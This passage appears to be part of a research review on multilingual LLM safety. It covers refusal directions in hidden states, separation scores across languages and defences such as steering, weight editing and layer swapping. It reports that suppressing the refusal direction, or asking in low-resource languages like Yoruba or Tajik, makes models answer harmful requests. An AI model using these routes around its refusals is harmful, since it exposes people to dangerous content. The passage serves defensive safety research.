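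Grading and translation errors cannot explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues used the same Japanese prompts and the same judge for every model, but Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 25.0% of the prompts, while Gemma 2 failed to refuse 5.4%. In the joint test, when an English answer and its counterpart received different ratings, their content really did differ in more than 80% of cases.

### One direction for many languages

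Researchers compute a refusal direction like a steering vector, by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They do this at several layers and token positions and keep the direction that affects refusals most. Wang and colleagues computed it from English prompts in models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Suppressing the English direction made the models much less likely to refuse in every language tested, and strengthening it made them more likely to refuse. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. The directions were also roughly parallel, so the models seem to use the same internal signal to refuse in many languages.

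This result is evidence against a refusal mechanism that only English prompts can reveal. However, it is compatible with internal translation into English, as is the transfer of English safety training. The method also favours similarity between the directions, because the researchers removed harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse before computing each one. The directions therefore describe what successful refusals have in common and reveal less about the harmful requests that the model answers.

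In Ivanova's experiments, the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little effect, but the English direction still controlled the few refusals that occurred in those languages. Suppressing the English direction reduced refusals from about 12% to 2% in Bashkir and from 8% to 1% in Tajik. Qwen therefore seems to use a shared refusal mechanism in Tajik but rarely activates it.

The Bashkir and Tajik directions may be weak because of how researchers compute them. If a model barely distinguishes harmful Tajik requests from harmless ones, the difference between their average activations will be mostly noise. The result also depends on the layer researchers choose. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two were more similar at layers 35 to 40.

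### How clearly harmful requests stand out

Two languages can share a refusal direction and still differ in how far harmful requests move the hidden state along it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the state passes 5 on this direction, whatever the language. If harmful English requests average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, fewer than 1% fall below the threshold. If harmful requests in another language average 6 with the same spread, 31% fall below it. If they average 2, 93% do.

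Wang and colleagues measured how well the two kinds of request separate with the silhouette score. For each hidden state, a is the average distance to other states of the same kind and b is the average distance to states of the other kind:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A score near 1 means that harmful and harmless requests form clearly separate groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

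| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the clearest separation, as measured by silhouette score, in all three models. In Gemma 2, the five languages rank in the same order by separation and by refusal rate. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-highest separation and by far the fewest refusals, so weak separation cannot fully explain why refusals are less reliable in some languages.

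The score counts any difference between the two groups, not just differences along the refusal direction. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so a model could distinguish them in Yoruba by subject and style without recognising the harm. Oppong and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only movement along the English direction, which was slight in nearly every case. They also trained a classifier to recognise harmful English prompts from the hidden states. It was highly accurate in English, but it often rated harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi as unlikely to be harmful.

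Ivanova's results fit the separation account better. In Qwen2.5-14B, the silhouette score fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Refusals fell in the same order, except that Tajik had slightly fewer than Bashkir.

The best evidence that a request's position matters comes from an intervention by Wang and colleagues. They found that when models answered harmful requests, their internal states lay between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests they refused. When the researchers shifted these states towards the refused group, the models refused nearly all of the requests.

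Poor separation should also lead models to refuse some harmless requests. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused about 16 of 3,600 medical questions in nine languages, and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu. This is weak evidence, because the refusals were few and GPT-5.4 refused only about two questions in total.

### Bringing other languages closer to English

If harmful requests in some languages fail to activate the shared refusal direction, developers could strengthen that direction in the model's hidden states. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B's hidden states lowered the share of harmful Yoruba requests it failed to refuse from 58% to 28%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the same method lowered the share from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The proportional reduction was largest in Belarusian, where the model already refused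 most requests. These tests used only harmful requests, and adding the direction to every hidden state would probably also make the model refuse harmless ones.

A more selective defence would change only how the model represents harmful requests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates a small change to the model's weights that maps harmful requests in low-resource languages onto the patterns that lead to safe behaviour in English. The method needs a few example prompts and no further training. To protect the model's other abilities, it keeps the change perpendicular to the directions that represent them.

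Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, combined a model tuned for safety in English with one tuned for a low-resource language by swapping or blending selected layers. The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and did about as well as the language-specific models on general tests. This suggests that the English safety layers can use hidden states from requests in other languages, at least when the two models are similar enough.

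*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses a model's own behaviour in English, or another language where it is already safe, as the training target. The method gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for safety, and it outperformed other defences across several models.

These methods use English as the target because the models refuse most reliably in it. The methods' success would not mean that English is the language of the shared space. German, Chinese and Thai all yielded effective refusal directions, so these languages might also work as targets.

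Developers can also translate a request before checking it for harm. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of published methods, this works better than using multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The approach depends on the quality of the translation rather than on the chat model's internal representations.

### What each explanation predicts for balanced models

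Balanced models could help separate the possible causes. Suppose a balanced Japanese-English model received safety training only in English. The table shows what each explanation predicts for its refusals in Japanese.

| Explanation | Prediction for Japanese |
|---|---|
| Weak mapping into the shared space | Nearly as reliable as in English |
| Too little safety data in the language | Still less reliable than in English |
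| Poor comprehension of the request | As reliable as the model's general ability in Japanese would suggest |
| Errors in translation or grading | The same apparent gap as in an English-centric model |

Weak mapping best explains why refusals are less reliable in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. The shared refusal direction still works in these languages, but harmful requests seldom activate it. A balanced Japanese-English model would probably not help Yoruba speakers, because it would have been trained on little Yoruba text.

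A lack of safety data better explains some of the gaps between widely used languages. Meta officially supports Thai in Llama 3.1, but not Japanese. Llama failed to refuse 10% of the Thai requests and 25% of the Japanese ones, while Qwen and Gemma each showed a difference of only about one percentage point. This suggests that Meta's tuning improved refusals in Thai. However, Llama also refused reliably in Dutch and Russian, which Meta does not officially support. Safety training may have carried over to them from better-covered European languages.

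Poor comprehension probably contributes to less reliable refusals in small and older models. On exam questions translated into Yoruba, five Claude models scored between 46.1% and 78.9% of their English level, according to an older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page. On the current page, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.2% of its English level in Swahili, so comprehension should matter much less for that model in that language. However, exam questions do not test whether a model recognises harm. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safer. In the joint test, a model gave an acceptable answer to one French prompt only because it had misread the instruction.

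Translation and grading errors clearly distort the measured gap in refusals between languages, but they do not explain why models differ so much on the same prompts. If these errors were the main cause of the gap, changing the training mix would make little difference to it.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* treats pretraining and safety-tuning coverage as separate hypotheses, and says that testing them requires controlled comparisons and better information about training data. For example, researchers could fine-tune LLM-jp-3 and Llama-2 on the same English safety examples, then have native speakers grade their refusals in Japanese. If LLM-jp-3 refused almost as reliably in Japanese as in English and Llama-2 did not, the difference would point to pretraining. If the gap between Japanese and English was similar in both models, a lack of Japanese safety data would be the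 more likely cause.
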